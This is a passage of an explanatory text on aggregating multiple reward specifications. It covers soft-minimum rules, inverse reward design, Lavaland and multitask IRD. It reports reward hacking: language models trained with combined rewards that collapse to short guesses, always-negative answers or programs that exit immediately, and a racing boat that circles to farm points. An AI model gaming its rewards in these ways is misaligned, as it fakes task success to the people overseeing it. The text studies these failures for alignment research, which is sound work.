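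With the vase in the room, the robot breaks it under every rule in the table. All five scores are 12, so a cautious rule has no disagreement to penalise. Small differences between the scores wouldn't help much either. The soft minimum, a weighted average and any score picked from the sorted list all fail to reject a shared loophole. The standard deviation rule is a partial exception because its result can be below the lowest score. It might reject a shared loophole if the scores differed enough, but it would also reject a good behaviour with the same scores.

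### How the soft minimum connects the others

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that several of these rules are versions of one formula. They study reward models learned from human feedback, but the mathematics applies to any set of scores. Suppose the adversary who chooses the weights in the maximin game is penalized for moving away from equal weights. The penalty is b times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal weights, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The adversary's best weight on specification i is then proportional to exp(−rᵢ/b), and the weighted score plus the penalty equals the soft minimum.

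When b is close to zero, there is almost no penalty for moving the weights, so the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score, which gives the minimum. When b is very large, the weights stay equal and the result is the mean. For the sofa, the faulty fifth specification gets 83% of the weight at b = 10 and 31% at b = 50, compared with 20% in an ordinary average. The average of the lowest m scores comes from a similar game, in which there is no penalty for moving the weights but no specification may get more than 1/m of the total.

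The soft minimum can also be expanded as a series:

soft minimum = μ − σ²/(2b) + κ/(6b²) − …

where κ is the average cubed distance from the mean. Stopping after the second term gives the mean minus a multiple of the variance, a common rule for ensembles of learned reward models. Hahami and colleagues note that this is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution. Otherwise it can be far too harsh. For the dustbin at b = 10 it gives 8 − 58.8 = −50.8, although the lowest score is only −20 and no weighting of the five scores could produce a number below that. The variance also depends on the units in a different way from the standard deviation. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies σ by ten but σ² by a hundred, so the designer has to reset the multiplier. The parameter b is in the same units as the scores and has to be rescaled with them.

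Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance version for small ensembles, because the later terms are hard to estimate from a few members. With five members, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%. This advice treats the members as a sample from a wider distribution of possible rewards. If the designer only wants to combine the five formulas at hand, there is nothing to estimate and the exact soft minimum is easy to compute. Hahami and colleagues suggest conditional value at risk instead when extreme scores make the soft minimum's exponentials unstable.

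They also derive a version with the signs reversed, b times the log of the mean of exp(r/b), from a Bayesian argument that treats a high reward as evidence that a behaviour is optimal. This version is never below the mean, so disagreement between specifications raises a behaviour's score. At b = 10, it gives the dustbin 40.9 points and the sofa 7.9. Caution therefore needs a justification beyond uncertainty about the reward, which is that an optimiser tends to select behaviours that some specification overrates, so the errors in their scores are mostly overestimates.

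Smith and colleagues arrived at a similar rule while seeking an agent that avoids losses on any of its objectives without freezing whenever every option involves a trade-off. Their function gives diminishing returns to gains and an exponentially growing penalty to losses. Summing −exp(−rᵢ/b) over the specifications, which has the same general shape, ranks behaviours exactly as the soft minimum does. On a toy task with breakable bottles, their agent found a solution faster than one that had to reach a safety threshold before pursuing performance.

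### When training drifts towards the easier reward

All of this assumes that the agent finds the behaviour with the best combined score. In practice, training moves towards that behaviour gradually, by reinforcing whatever the agent already does that earns reward. Two groups reported in 2026 that, during this process, the way rewards are combined can do damage even when each reward is valid.

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems with two rewards, each either 0 or 1. One rewarded a correct answer. The other rewarded a response under 200 tokens (words or parts of words) or, in separate runs, a negative final answer, which is correct for only about 5% of the problems. The training method, GRPO, has the model write a group of responses to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table shows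 the share of new problems that models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Reward used in training | Short response, 1.7B | Short response, 4B | Negative answer, 1.7B | Negative answer, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Average of the two | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 90% correctness, 10% other | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
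| Minimum of the two | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Each standardised, then added | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |

With the average, responses in the first setting shrank to nine tokens, only enough for a guess, and almost every answer in the second setting was negative. The same thing happened with programming tasks. The second reward there was for programs that finished within three milliseconds, which no correct program did. As a result, 98% of the smaller model's programs exited immediately, and the model solved none of the test problems.

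Li and colleagues explain the drift with a model of two actions. Suppose a shortcut always earns the brevity reward and is correct 10% of the time, while a proper attempt is correct 91% of the time and short 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.55 for the shortcut and 0.505 for the proper attempt. They prove that an idealised, noise-free version of GRPO ends up always taking the shortcut, whatever the model did at first. The proof covers every rule that treats the two rewards alike, never gives a lower score when one reward rises, and gives a higher score for one success than for none. When both rewards are 0 or 1, these rules include the mean, the soft minimum for any b, and the mean minus any fraction of a standard deviation less than one.

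The theorem doesn't cover the minimum, which gives no reward when only one of the two rewards is earned. But in the same example, both actions earn the two rewards together 10% of the time, so the minimum doesn't favor the proper attempt. Every long correct solution scores zero because it fails the brevity reward. In the experiments, the minimum did about as badly as the average in three of the four cases and stalled at 0.387 in the other.

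Giving the second reward less weight did not reliably help. GRPO divides each response's advantage by the spread of scores in its group. If no response in the group solves a hard problem, only the second reward differs between responses, and the division makes a gap of 0.1 count as much as a gap of 1. On the smaller model, almost all answers were negative at every weight from 0.1 to 0.5. Giving correctness priority and counting brevity only for correct answers did work, and kept the scores for short responses at 0.453 and 0.581.

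In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) track this drift in a model trained with equal weights on accuracy, format and length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model learned the format and length rewards first because they were easier to earn. After that, most groups of responses contained few correct ones to reinforce, which made it hard for accuracy to recover. Average accuracy on three sets of test problems fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% after. The effect is not universal, since a weaker model improved from 8.5% to 15.9% with the same fixed weights. Their remedy adjusts the weights during training to favour any reward that is low, unstable or no longer improving, and it raised the two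 models' accuracy to 60.7% and 18.6%.

These rewards measure different qualities, so the results do not carry over directly to several specifications of one goal. A short wrong answer really is short, so the brevity reward scores it correctly. The reward for negative answers is closer to a faulty specification, like a grader that accepts any negative number, but it also rejects about 95% of correct answers. If both rewards were reasonable specifications of the same goal, good behaviour should usually satisfy both. Suppose a proper attempt earns both rewards half the time and neither otherwise, while a shortcut always earns at least one and earns both 10% of the time. The average still favours the shortcut, by 0.55 to 0.5, but the minimum now favours the proper attempt, by 0.5 to 0.1.

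Yuan and colleagues also tested a case a little closer to this, with learned scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence that mostly rose and fell together. Equal weights did nearly as well as adjusted ones. One of the models scored 57.9 points out of 100 before training, 78.9 after training with equal weights, and 79.5 with adjusted weights. But the same learned reward model supplied the scores for training and testing, so a flaw common to all three scores would have raised the results in both.

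## Inverse reward design: reading one specification as evidence

All the rules so far take each specification literally, so breaking the vase carries no penalty if no formula mentions it. Inverse reward design (IRD), which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats a specification as evidence of what its author wanted. The author wrote weights that suited the training environment (the setting they tested in or had in mind), but many other weights would have suited it just as well. IRD gives each alternative a probability of being the true reward, so a robot can be cautious about lava even though nobody wrote a penalty for it.

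### From the specification back to the true reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, following earlier work by Singh and colleagues, call the task of choosing a reward specification the reward design problem. The specification's author knows the true reward, at least implicitly, and has one environment in mind. They have a set of specifications to choose from and a rough model of how the agent would behave under each. They try to pick one that makes the agent behave well in that environment, as judged by the true reward. The inverse problem is to infer the true reward from their choice.

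This requires an assumption about how authors choose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a specification is likely to the extent that it leads to truly good behaviour in the training environment. Let w̃ be the written weights, and let φ̃ be the average feature totals the robot collects by following w̃ in the training environment. If the true weights are w, this behaviour is worth w · φ̃, and the model says

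P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

The number β represents the author's skill. At β = 0, the author chooses a specification at random. At β = 1, the author is about 2.7 times less likely to choose a specification whose training behaviour is worth one point less than another's, and about 22,000 times less likely to choose one whose training behaviour is worth ten points less.

The written weights affect this formula only through φ̃, the behaviour they produce. Two specifications that lead to the same behaviour in training therefore support the same conclusions about the true reward, even if their weights are very different.

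Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each candidate w after seeing the specification:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, the probability of w before seeing the specification. The constant Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w · φ̃′) over every specification w̃′ that the author could have written, where φ̃′ is the behaviour w̃′ would have produced. Dividing by Z(w) compares what the author achieved with what they could have achieved. A candidate gains no probability by adding a hundred points to every behaviour, because Z(w) grows by the same factor as the numerator.

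Z(w) also makes the posterior hard to compute. It makes the probabilities of the possible specifications add up to 1 for a given candidate w, and its value varies from one candidate to the next. Bayesian methods therefore can't ignore it as they usually ignore the constant that makes the posterior add up to 1, which is the same for every candidate. Computing each term in Z(w) requires solving a planning problem to find out how the robot would behave, and if the weights can be any real numbers, there are infinitely many terms.

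Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the method to how people interpret speech. Someone who says that some of the apples are red usually implies that not all are, because otherwise they would have said "all". Similarly, if the training map contains lava, an author who wants the robot to keep off it has a reason to write a penalty, so leaving the penalty out is evidence that the author doesn't mind the robot crossing lava. We can't infer this from the omission if the map has no lava, because the author then has no such reason to write a penalty.

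### Two approximations

The first approximation replaces the full sum with a sample. The designer draws, say, a few hundred specifications, works out the robot's training behaviour under each, and adds up the resulting terms. The program can compute these behaviours once and reuse them for every candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it helped to add a term for the behaviour that is optimal under the candidate w itself. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains that the largest term in a sum of exponentials tends to dominate. No behaviour scores higher under w than the one that is optimal for it, so if the sample missed every behaviour that w rates highly, Z(w) would be too small and w would look more probable than it should. The extra term prevents this but requires solving a new planning problem for each candidate.

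The second approximation borrows from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. In a common version of that method, an expert with weights w shows trajectory ξ with probability proportional to exp(w · φ(ξ)). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace Z(w) with

(∫ exp(w · φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

where the integral runs over all the trajectories possible in the training environment. The likelihood then becomes

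[exp(w · φ̃) / ∫ exp(w · φ(ξ)) dξ]^β

The expression in brackets is the probability that the expert gives one demonstration with feature totals φ̃. Raising it to the power β gives the probability of β such demonstrations. So the robot works out how it would behave under the written reward in the training environment, then learns from that behaviour as if the author had demonstrated it β times. We count more demonstrations when we think the author is better at writing rewards.

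IRD therefore uses the specification only through the behaviour it produces in one environment. The model of errors also has a weakness, because the β demonstrations are all copies of that one behaviour. If the author made a mistake that affects the behaviour, a higher β makes the robot more confident in the mistake without adding information.

### Why the weight on lava cancels

Suppose one feature counts the lava cells the robot crosses, and the training environment contains no lava. Let ℓ be the true weight on lava and u all the other true weights.

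1. Every trajectory in the training environment has a lava count of zero, so the value of any training behaviour depends on u alone.
2. The numerator, exp(β w · φ̃), therefore doesn't depend on ℓ.
3. Z(w) is a sum of similar terms, one for each specification the author might have written. All of these also produce behaviour with a lava count of zero, so Z(w) doesn't depend on ℓ either.
4. The likelihood is the same for every value of ℓ. Given u, the posterior on ℓ is equal to the prior.

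If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior on the lava weight equals its prior. Otherwise, learning about grass can shift the estimate for lava, but only through the dependence already in the prior. The second approximation gives the same result because it also uses only training trajectories. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) confirms that IRD cannot infer the weight of a feature absent from training.

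The cancellation requires that no possible trajectory reaches lava. If the training map had lava and the robot went around it, φ̃ still has a lava count of zero, but Z(w) now includes specifications that would have sent the robot across. Candidates that reward lava get a larger Z(w) and become less likely, so the detour is evidence that lava isn't good. It provides little evidence of how bad lava is, because a mild penalty and a severe one might have produced the same detour.

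Mindermann and colleagues give a similar example with a flight-booking agent. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Her first formula counts only price, and the agent picks a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a penalty of 5 for each stop, the agent picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she considers the job finished. She has forgotten overnight flights because the agent never wrongly chose one in testing. Her formula shows only that the $7 flight was the best on offer, which is consistent with many attitudes to overnight flights.

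The open posterior keeps the robot off lava only because the robot plans for the worst of the sampled rewards. If the prior is symmetric around zero, about half of those rewards penalise lava, but the average lava weight is zero. A robot that maximises expected reward will then cross lava as readily as one that follows a formula with no lava term.

### Comparison with a minimum over literal specifications

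Author A did not have a dustbin in mind when writing the cleaning robot's formula, so under IRD the weight on tipped dirt is still uncertain. Suppose it is −1, 0 or +1 per unit, and the weight on collected dirt is known to be 1. Tipping out a thousand units and collecting 99 is then worth −901, 99 or 1099, while collecting the ten units on the floor is worth 10 in all three cases. A robot that plans for the worst case therefore collects the ten units, even if A's faulty formula is the only one it has. When the robot instead maximised the minimum of A's and C's literal scores, it tipped out the dustbin, because neither formula penalised doing so.

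A minimum over literal specifications can use only the disagreements that somebody wrote down. IRD also covers disagreements between rewards that nobody wrote, provided nothing in the training environment could have distinguished them. These include disagreements over breaking the vase, if the robot has a feature that registers a broken vase and A's training room contained nothing breakable.

*Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead measures uncertainty in the text of the formula. In its system, language models design the reward code, a measure of uncertainty identifies ambiguous components for refinement, and a separate search tunes each term. This may improve the terms that are in the code, but if the designer forgot about a vase, the code has no ambiguous component for the measure to identify.

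IRD also discards information that a minimum would keep. Suppose a careful author adds a penalty of 50 for touching lava, although the training map has no lava. The penalty doesn't change the robot's behaviour in training, so the posterior on lava is still the prior, as it would be if the author had written nothing or a bonus of 50. Similarly, the heavy penalty for tipped dirt in B's formula counts as evidence only if B's training room had a dustbin. The minimum of A and B uses that penalty regardless of where B was working.

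### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The robot moves in four directions and should reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava, and cells of the same type tended to be next to each other. The researchers compared a robot that followed the written reward literally with robots that used IRD, one for each approximation. They measured the share of runs in which each robot entered a lava cell.

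The task had four versions. In the first, the side-effect version, the robot could recognise all four kinds of terrain, including lava, but the author had considered only the other three. This is the case where the lava weight cancels.

The second version modelled reward hacking. The robot had two sensors, each with its own indicators for dirt, grass and target. The sensors always agreed in training, but lava made them disagree on the test maps. In Hadfield-Menell's thesis, a lava cell might register as a target on the first sensor and as grass on the second, and the written reward used only the first sensor. A robot that followed this reward literally might then head for the lava if it was closer than the real target.

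The derivation for this version is similar to the one for lava. Let a be the true weight on the first sensor's target indicator and b the weight on the second's. The two indicators are always equal in training, so only a + b affects the value of any behaviour there, and the training data cannot determine a and b separately. Suppose the two sensors' weights sum to 1 for a target and −0.2 for grass. A real target is worth 1 however the weights divide, because both sensors recognise it. The deceptive cell is worth 1 if only the first sensor matters and −0.2 if only the second does, so a cautious robot goes to the real target.

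In the other two versions, each cell produced 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on its terrain type, and the robot had no indicator for lava or any other terrain. The author wanted 1 point for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot that lava might exist. In the raw-observation version, the written reward was a linear formula fitted to a thousand examples of the three familiar terrains. In the classifier version, a program first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the written reward scored the labels.

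| Version | What could mislead a literal robot | Result with IRD |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | The weight on lava was never tested | Entered lava less often than the literal robot |
| Reward hacking | Lava looks like a target to one sensor | Entered lava less often than the literal robot |
| Raw observations | The fitted formula gives lava an arbitrary score | Much the same as in the first two versions |
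| Classifier labels | Some lava cells get the label "target" | Much worse than with raw observations, as was the literal robot |

The raw-observation result is the most encouraging because no feature in it stands for lava. Roughly speaking, three kinds of terrain fix three combinations of the fifty weights and leave the others open. Lava produces an unfamiliar combination of numbers, so rewards that fit the training behaviour equally well give it very different scores. The cautious robot therefore avoids it.

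Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give separate reasons why the classifier hurt each robot. A single bad label is enough to hurt the literal robot. If a map has five lava cells and the classifier is equally likely to call each one dirt, grass or target, the chance that at least one becomes a false target is 87%. For the IRD robots, the problem is in the inference, which plans its training behaviour on terrain that the classifier has already labelled. The labels are a non-linear function of the fifty numbers, but the candidate rewards are linear in those numbers. The inference therefore has to find a linear reward that reproduces the behaviour and also estimate how uncertain that reward is. With raw observations, the written reward is already linear, which makes finding a matching reward much easier.

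These experiments support the derivation, but they are weaker evidence of how useful IRD would be in practice. The measure records only contact with lava, so a robot that never moved would get a perfect result. The unfamiliar terrain was also always harmful, so avoiding it could never worsen the robot's result. No person wrote any of the rewards, and in the first two versions the program picked the weights at random. A conference reviewer called the environments toy examples and asked for a realistic task with a reward from a human.

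### What the inference assumes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that IRD cannot be expected to perform well unless the prior covers the true reward or something close to it. Their candidates are all linear in the features, and whether a linear reward is good enough depends on how the features are encoded. As an example, they suggest describing terrain by its red, green and blue values. On their maps, targets are yellow, grass is green and lava is red. Pure yellow is the sum of pure red and pure green, so any linear reward must give a target the value of lava plus the value of grass. If the true reward makes lava and grass negative but targets positive, it is not among the candidates, and no amount of evidence can lead to it.

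The robot may show no sign of this problem. Mindermann and colleagues ran simulations in which the true reward had hundreds of terms for interactions between features, using a form of IRD in which the author answers a series of questions. When the inference wrongly assumed a linear reward, the posterior ended up with little spread, but the robot chose poorly in new environments. A planner that uses the worst sampled reward would get little protection in this case, because its caution depends on that spread.

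Even with the right features, IRD depends mostly on the prior in the cases where it is supposed to help. For an untested feature, the posterior is the same as the prior, so the robot avoids lava only because somebody chose a prior in which lava might be bad. One reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what to do about the prior and noted that there would be no universal answer. If half the prior's weight is on rewards that penalise lava, fifty samples will almost certainly include one, but if only 1% of the weight is on such rewards, fifty samples will include none 61% of the time. A prior that allows extreme penalties on everything would keep the robot away from anything new.

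Scaling up the inference can also remove uncertainty that should remain. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies a relative of IRD to language models. It infers a distribution over reward weights from behaviour, without any written reward, and treats a wide posterior as a sign that many rewards fit. To make this tractable, it approximates the posterior with a separate normal distribution for each weight. This is harmless for a feature that never appeared in training, but it would not be in the two-sensor version of Lavaland. Suppose the weights a and b each have a prior standard deviation of 1, and the training behaviour fixes their sum to within about 0.1. The exact posterior still leaves each weight with a standard deviation of 0.71, because one can rise as the other falls. Separate normal distributions cannot represent that trade-off, and the best fit by the usual criterion gives each weight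 a standard deviation of 0.1. The robot would then be nearly certain of each sensor's weight, although the training data constrain only the sum.

IRD also needs an accurate record of what the designer considered when writing the reward, which log files don't usually contain. An early abstract by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gives the example of a designer who thinks of clean roads and writes a reward that makes a car drive too fast on snow. If the record contains only clean roads, the robot stays uncertain about the reward for driving fast on snow. But if the simulator also generated some snowy roads that the designer never looked at, and the robot treats the whole simulator as the training environment, it will infer that the designer approved of driving fast on snow. Leaving out something the designer did consider is less dangerous, because it makes the robot too cautious.

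IRD uses the environment as its main guide to which weights to trust. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead assumes that, given the true reward, the specification is independent of the environment, so knowing the environment does not help in interpreting the specification.

The last assumption, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list as a limitation, is that errors are independent and identically distributed. The model treats an author's mistakes as random slips, which are less likely the more they reduce true reward in training. The size of the slips also matters, and β, which controls it, has to be set by hand. Mindermann and colleagues warn that setting β too high can lead to overfitting, while setting it too low wastes information. In their simulations, the inference used the same β as the simulated author, an advantage that a robot working for a real person would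 not have.

### When the loophole was already at work in training

IRD is designed for mistakes that do no harm in training and appear only later. If a loophole already affects the training behaviour and the author doesn't notice, IRD's inference is wrong because it treats that behaviour as an example of what the author wants.

Suppose A tests the cleaning robot in a room that does have the dustbin. The robot tips out the thousand units and collects 99, and A looks only at the full bag and is satisfied. To keep the calculation small, suppose there are two candidates for the true reward, each with a prior probability of 50%. Both give a point for each unit collected. The first has no penalty for tipping, while the second, which is the true reward, deducts a point for each unit tipped. Suppose also that A could have written only one other formula, which deducts a point for each unit tipped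 and would have made the robot collect ten units and wait. With β = 0.01, the results are as follows.

| A's training room | Candidate | Worth of the behaviour A's formula produced | Worth of the behaviour under the other formula | Chance that A writes this formula | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dustbin | Tipping is harmless | 10 | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| No dustbin | Tipping costs a point a unit | 10 | 10 | 50% | 50% |
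| Dustbin | Tipping is harmless | 99 | 10 | 71% | 99.98% |
| Dustbin | Tipping costs a point a unit | −901 | 10 | 0.01% | 0.02% |

If A's test has no dustbin, the true reward keeps its 50% probability and the cautious robot behaves well. If the test includes one, that probability falls to about 1 in 6,400. Fifty samples from this posterior would miss the true reward 99% of the time, and the robot would then tip out every dustbin it found. A's formula is the same in both cases, so the difference in behaviour depends on whether the flaw showed up in a test that A failed to check properly. Taking the minimum of A's and B's rewards as written would still work here, because B scores the dustbin routine at −901 wherever A did the testing.

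A lower β leaves more probability on the true reward but weakens the evidence. At β = 0.002, the true reward has a probability of 20%, which is enough for a sample of fifty to include it. But a formula that leaves all ten units on the floor is then only 2% less likely than one that gets the floor clean, so the robot learns almost nothing about ordinary cleaning either.

One of the examples that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use to motivate IRD is a loophole that the agent already exploited in training. Designers rewarded a boat in a racing game for its score, expecting this to make it win the race. Hadfield-Menell's thesis describes how the boat instead went round in circles in the wrong direction, collecting an item that raised its score, in the same game for which the designers had chosen the reward. IRD could help if the record of the training environment contained only tracks where a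 high score and a fast lap went together. If the record contained the actual game, IRD would infer that the designers wanted the boat to go round in circles.

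## Inferring the intended reward from several specifications

IRD leaves the weight on lava open because the author's training environment had no lava in it. Another author may have worked somewhere that did. A program can combine the evidence from several specifications of one task by multiplying their likelihoods:

P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(w̃ₙ | w, Mₙ)

Here w is a candidate for the true reward, w̃ᵢ is the ith specification, and Mᵢ is the training environment its author had in mind. Each factor is the likelihood that IRD uses for a single specification.

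This product rule is exact only if the specifications are conditionally independent given the true reward. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) interprets this to mean that the designer bases each specification on the true reward and one environment, without being influenced by the other specifications or environments. Without this assumption, the program would have to use the probability of the second specification given the true reward and the first specification, then the probability of the third given the true reward and the first two, and so on.

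In the cleaning robot example, suppose again that the true reward either ignores tipping out dirt or deducts a point per unit, with equal prior probability and β = 0.01. A's formula comes from a room without a dustbin, so it contributes a factor of 1 to the odds. Another author works in a room with the dustbin and deducts a point for each unit tipped. That formula is 3.4 times likelier if the true reward also deducts the point, so the product raises the probability of the true reward from 50% to 77%.

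### One designer, several environments

Ratner and colleagues wanted to make rewards easier to write. A designer who tunes one reward for several environments often fixes the behaviour in one and breaks it in another. In their method, the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, one at a time. The program then samples from the product posterior and plans with the average of the sampled rewards, though they also mention risk-averse planning as an alternative.

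Two studies tested the method on people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first, 30 participants used sliders to set the reward weights for a robot crossing five grid maps, none of which contained every type of terrain. Each participant wrote a separate reward for each map, then a single reward for all five. In the second, 60 participants set four weights for a robot arm with seven joints, one each for the hand's distance from a table, a vase, a person's head and the person's torso.

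The researchers measured how long people took, how easy they found the process, and the robot's regret in environments outside the training set. Regret is how much true reward the robot loses compared with the best possible behaviour. Writing separate rewards was significantly better on all three measures in both studies. On average it took 51.4% less time, scored 84.6% higher for ease of use and gave 69.8% less regret.

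Some of that advantage might have come from the inference rather than from writing the rewards separately. To check, Ratner and colleagues also ran the inference on the single joint reward, as if the designer had chosen it separately in each environment. This reduced the joint reward's regret in the grid study, but separate rewards still did significantly better in both studies.

Three follow-up experiments on grid maps, with 80 participants each, looked for conditions in which the method helps less. Separate rewards still took 25.7% less time and gave 43.6% less regret on average, but the advantage varied:

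- It was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With two types the trade-offs are trivial, and with all five the designer has to set every weight on every map anyway. In both cases the two methods did about equally well.
- With three, seven or nine maps instead of five, the difference in time was not significant, though regret and ease of use were still better.
- When only a few settings of the weights would produce the desired path on a map, the improvement in regret was smaller and not significant. Such maps are harder for the designer, but a reward that works on one is likely to be close to the true reward, so regret was lower overall.

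These studies are good evidence that the product rule can combine specifications with small tuning errors, but they provide much less evidence about whether errors are independent. The researchers showed participants the desired path, which they list as a limitation, and the sliders covered the relevant features, so participants could not misunderstand the task or forget the vase. Someone writing five specifications would be likely to repeat such mistakes in all of them.

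### When specifications conflict

Multiplying likelihoods can also go wrong when the specifications disagree. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. One method infers from her words that she prefers toast, and another infers from her choices that she prefers cake. At least one method has a wrong model of Alice. She may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better but give in to cake.

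Suppose her words are a thousand times more likely if she wants toast than if she wants cake, and twenty times more likely than if she wants pasta. Suppose also that her choices are a thousand times more likely if she wants cake than if she wants toast, and twenty times more likely than if she wants pasta. With equal priors, the product gives toast and cake 22% each and pasta 56%. Pasta gets the highest probability because it is only moderately unlikely under each source, while toast and cake are each almost impossible under one of them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect the normalised result to be "garbage" in such cases, and look for a method that gives a less certain result when the sources conflict.

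One of their models of error is independent per-feature corruption, in which each weight in each input has some chance of being wrong, regardless of whether the same weight is wrong in the other input. If the chance is 10%, a given weight is wrong in exactly one input 18% of the time and in both 1% of the time. So when the two weights differ, there is at least a 94% chance that one of them is right. This suggests considering every reward that takes each weight from one input or the other, which gives up to 2ᵏ mixtures for k features.

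Their agent can learn more about the reward later, so a useful posterior should tell it what to do now without closing off options it may want. They propose four desiderata:

1. The posterior should include all of these feature mixtures.
2. It should include intermediate trade-offs. If Alice asks for the shortest flight but usually books cheap ones, each of four flights, from nine hours for $1 to one hour for $9, might be what she wants.
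3. If both inputs lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the posterior should lead to it too. A household robot whose inputs both make it wash dishes with soap need not ask about soap.
4. The two inputs' behaviours should appear about equally often, so that an input with larger numbers does not drown out the other.

The third has three versions. The strong version applies to each feature separately. If both inputs produce the same total for a feature, every reward in the posterior must produce that total. The medium version applies only if the inputs produce the same totals for all features, and the weak version applies only if all the mixtures also produce those totals.

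### Multitask inverse reward design

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' own method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes behaviours instead of weights. To draw one reward from the posterior, the program

1. picks a random share b between 0 and 1,
2. simulates a set of trajectories, a share b of them from an agent that follows the first input and the rest from one that follows the second, and
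3. uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward whose behaviour has the same average feature totals as the whole set.

A variant with independent features, MIRD-IF, takes its trajectories from agents that follow the feature mixtures. The table compares both with five simpler methods.

| Method | Rewards in the posterior | Same behaviour (3) | Mixtures (1) | Trade-offs (2) | Balance (4) |
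|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | One weighted sum of the inputs | Medium | No | No | No |
| Gaussian | A normal distribution around the inputs' average | None | Yes | Yes | No |
| Averages of the inputs | Every weighted average of the two | Medium | No | No | Roughly |
| Averages of the mixtures | Every weighted average of the mixtures | Weak | Yes | Yes | Roughly |
| Uniform points | The mixtures, all equally likely | Weak | Yes | No | Yes |
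| MIRD | Rewards that reproduce a blend of the inputs' behaviours | Strong | No | No | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Rewards that reproduce a blend of the mixtures' behaviours | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No method meets every requirement. In a simulated kitchen that illustrates why, a robot can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast, and none of these steps is reversible. One input reward function gives 3 points for cake and 1 for pasta, and the other gives 3 for toast and 1 for pasta. The robot's planner avoids actions that would stop it from satisfying other rewards in the posterior.

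One of the feature mixtures takes the zero for cake from the second input and the zero for toast from the first, so only pasta earns any reward. The four methods that allow for such rewards left the flour unused. Optimizing either input alone would never produce pasta, so MIRD made dough, which keeps both cake and toast possible. The additive method had only one reward to optimize, so it made cake or toast directly.

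Whether the robot should keep the flour or make the dough depends on how far we trust the inputs where they agree. Alice may well want pasta if the inputs' errors are independent for each feature, but making it is a distraction if each input is right about some real task. Krasheninnikov and colleagues test both requirements in the same kitchen, and success in one test requires the opposite behaviour from success in the other.

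Too much uncertainty can also keep the robot from doing something useful. In another test, both inputs favoured cake, with weights of about 0.1 and 1. The Gaussian posterior had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which leaves a 22% chance that cake has negative reward, and the robot did not bake. With all the other methods, it made the cake. When one input rewarded toast and the other rewarded cake more weakly, the two MIRD methods were the least likely to make the robot choose toast over cake, though they sometimes made it do nothing. All of these results come from one small kitchen environment with five random seeds.

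### What the method guarantees, and what passes through it

Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove a bound on how low the true return can fall when following a reward from the MIRD posterior. Let F₁ and F₂ be the feature totals that result from following each of the two input rewards. By construction, following any reward in the posterior produces feature totals αF₁ + (1 − α)F₂ for some α between 0 and 1, provided the same slightly noisy planner generates all the behaviour. Because the true return is linear in the feature totals, it is the same weighted average of the two inputs' true returns, so it is never below the smaller one. At worst, then, following a reward in the posterior gives the same true return as following the worse input.

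This guarantee is weak if one input is terrible. For A and B in the room with the dustbin, the bound is −901, the true return of A's formula. The bound also applies only in the environment where the program simulated the behaviour.

The same construction determines what happens when the inputs agree. If F₁ and F₂ have the same total for some feature, every weighted average of them has that total too. So if two inputs produce the same behaviour on a feature, every reward in the posterior also produces it. This is the strong version of the third desideratum, and it means that if the inputs share an error, every reward in the posterior reproduces it.

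A's and C's formulas both make the robot tip out a thousand units and collect 99. If the planner is precise enough to find that routine, every reward that MIRD could infer from the pair also makes the robot tip out a thousand units. The posterior therefore has no uncertainty about this behaviour that a cautious planner could use. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that the third desideratum might be a problem if both inputs agree on undesirable behaviour.

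MIRD-IF only partly avoids this. Neither formula penalises tipping the dustbin, so no mixture of them does. One mixture combines A's zero reward for dirt in the bag with C's zero reward for each unit collected. A robot following it would leave the dustbin upright, but it would also leave the floor dirty because the mixture doesn't reward cleaning.

### Counting one mistake several times

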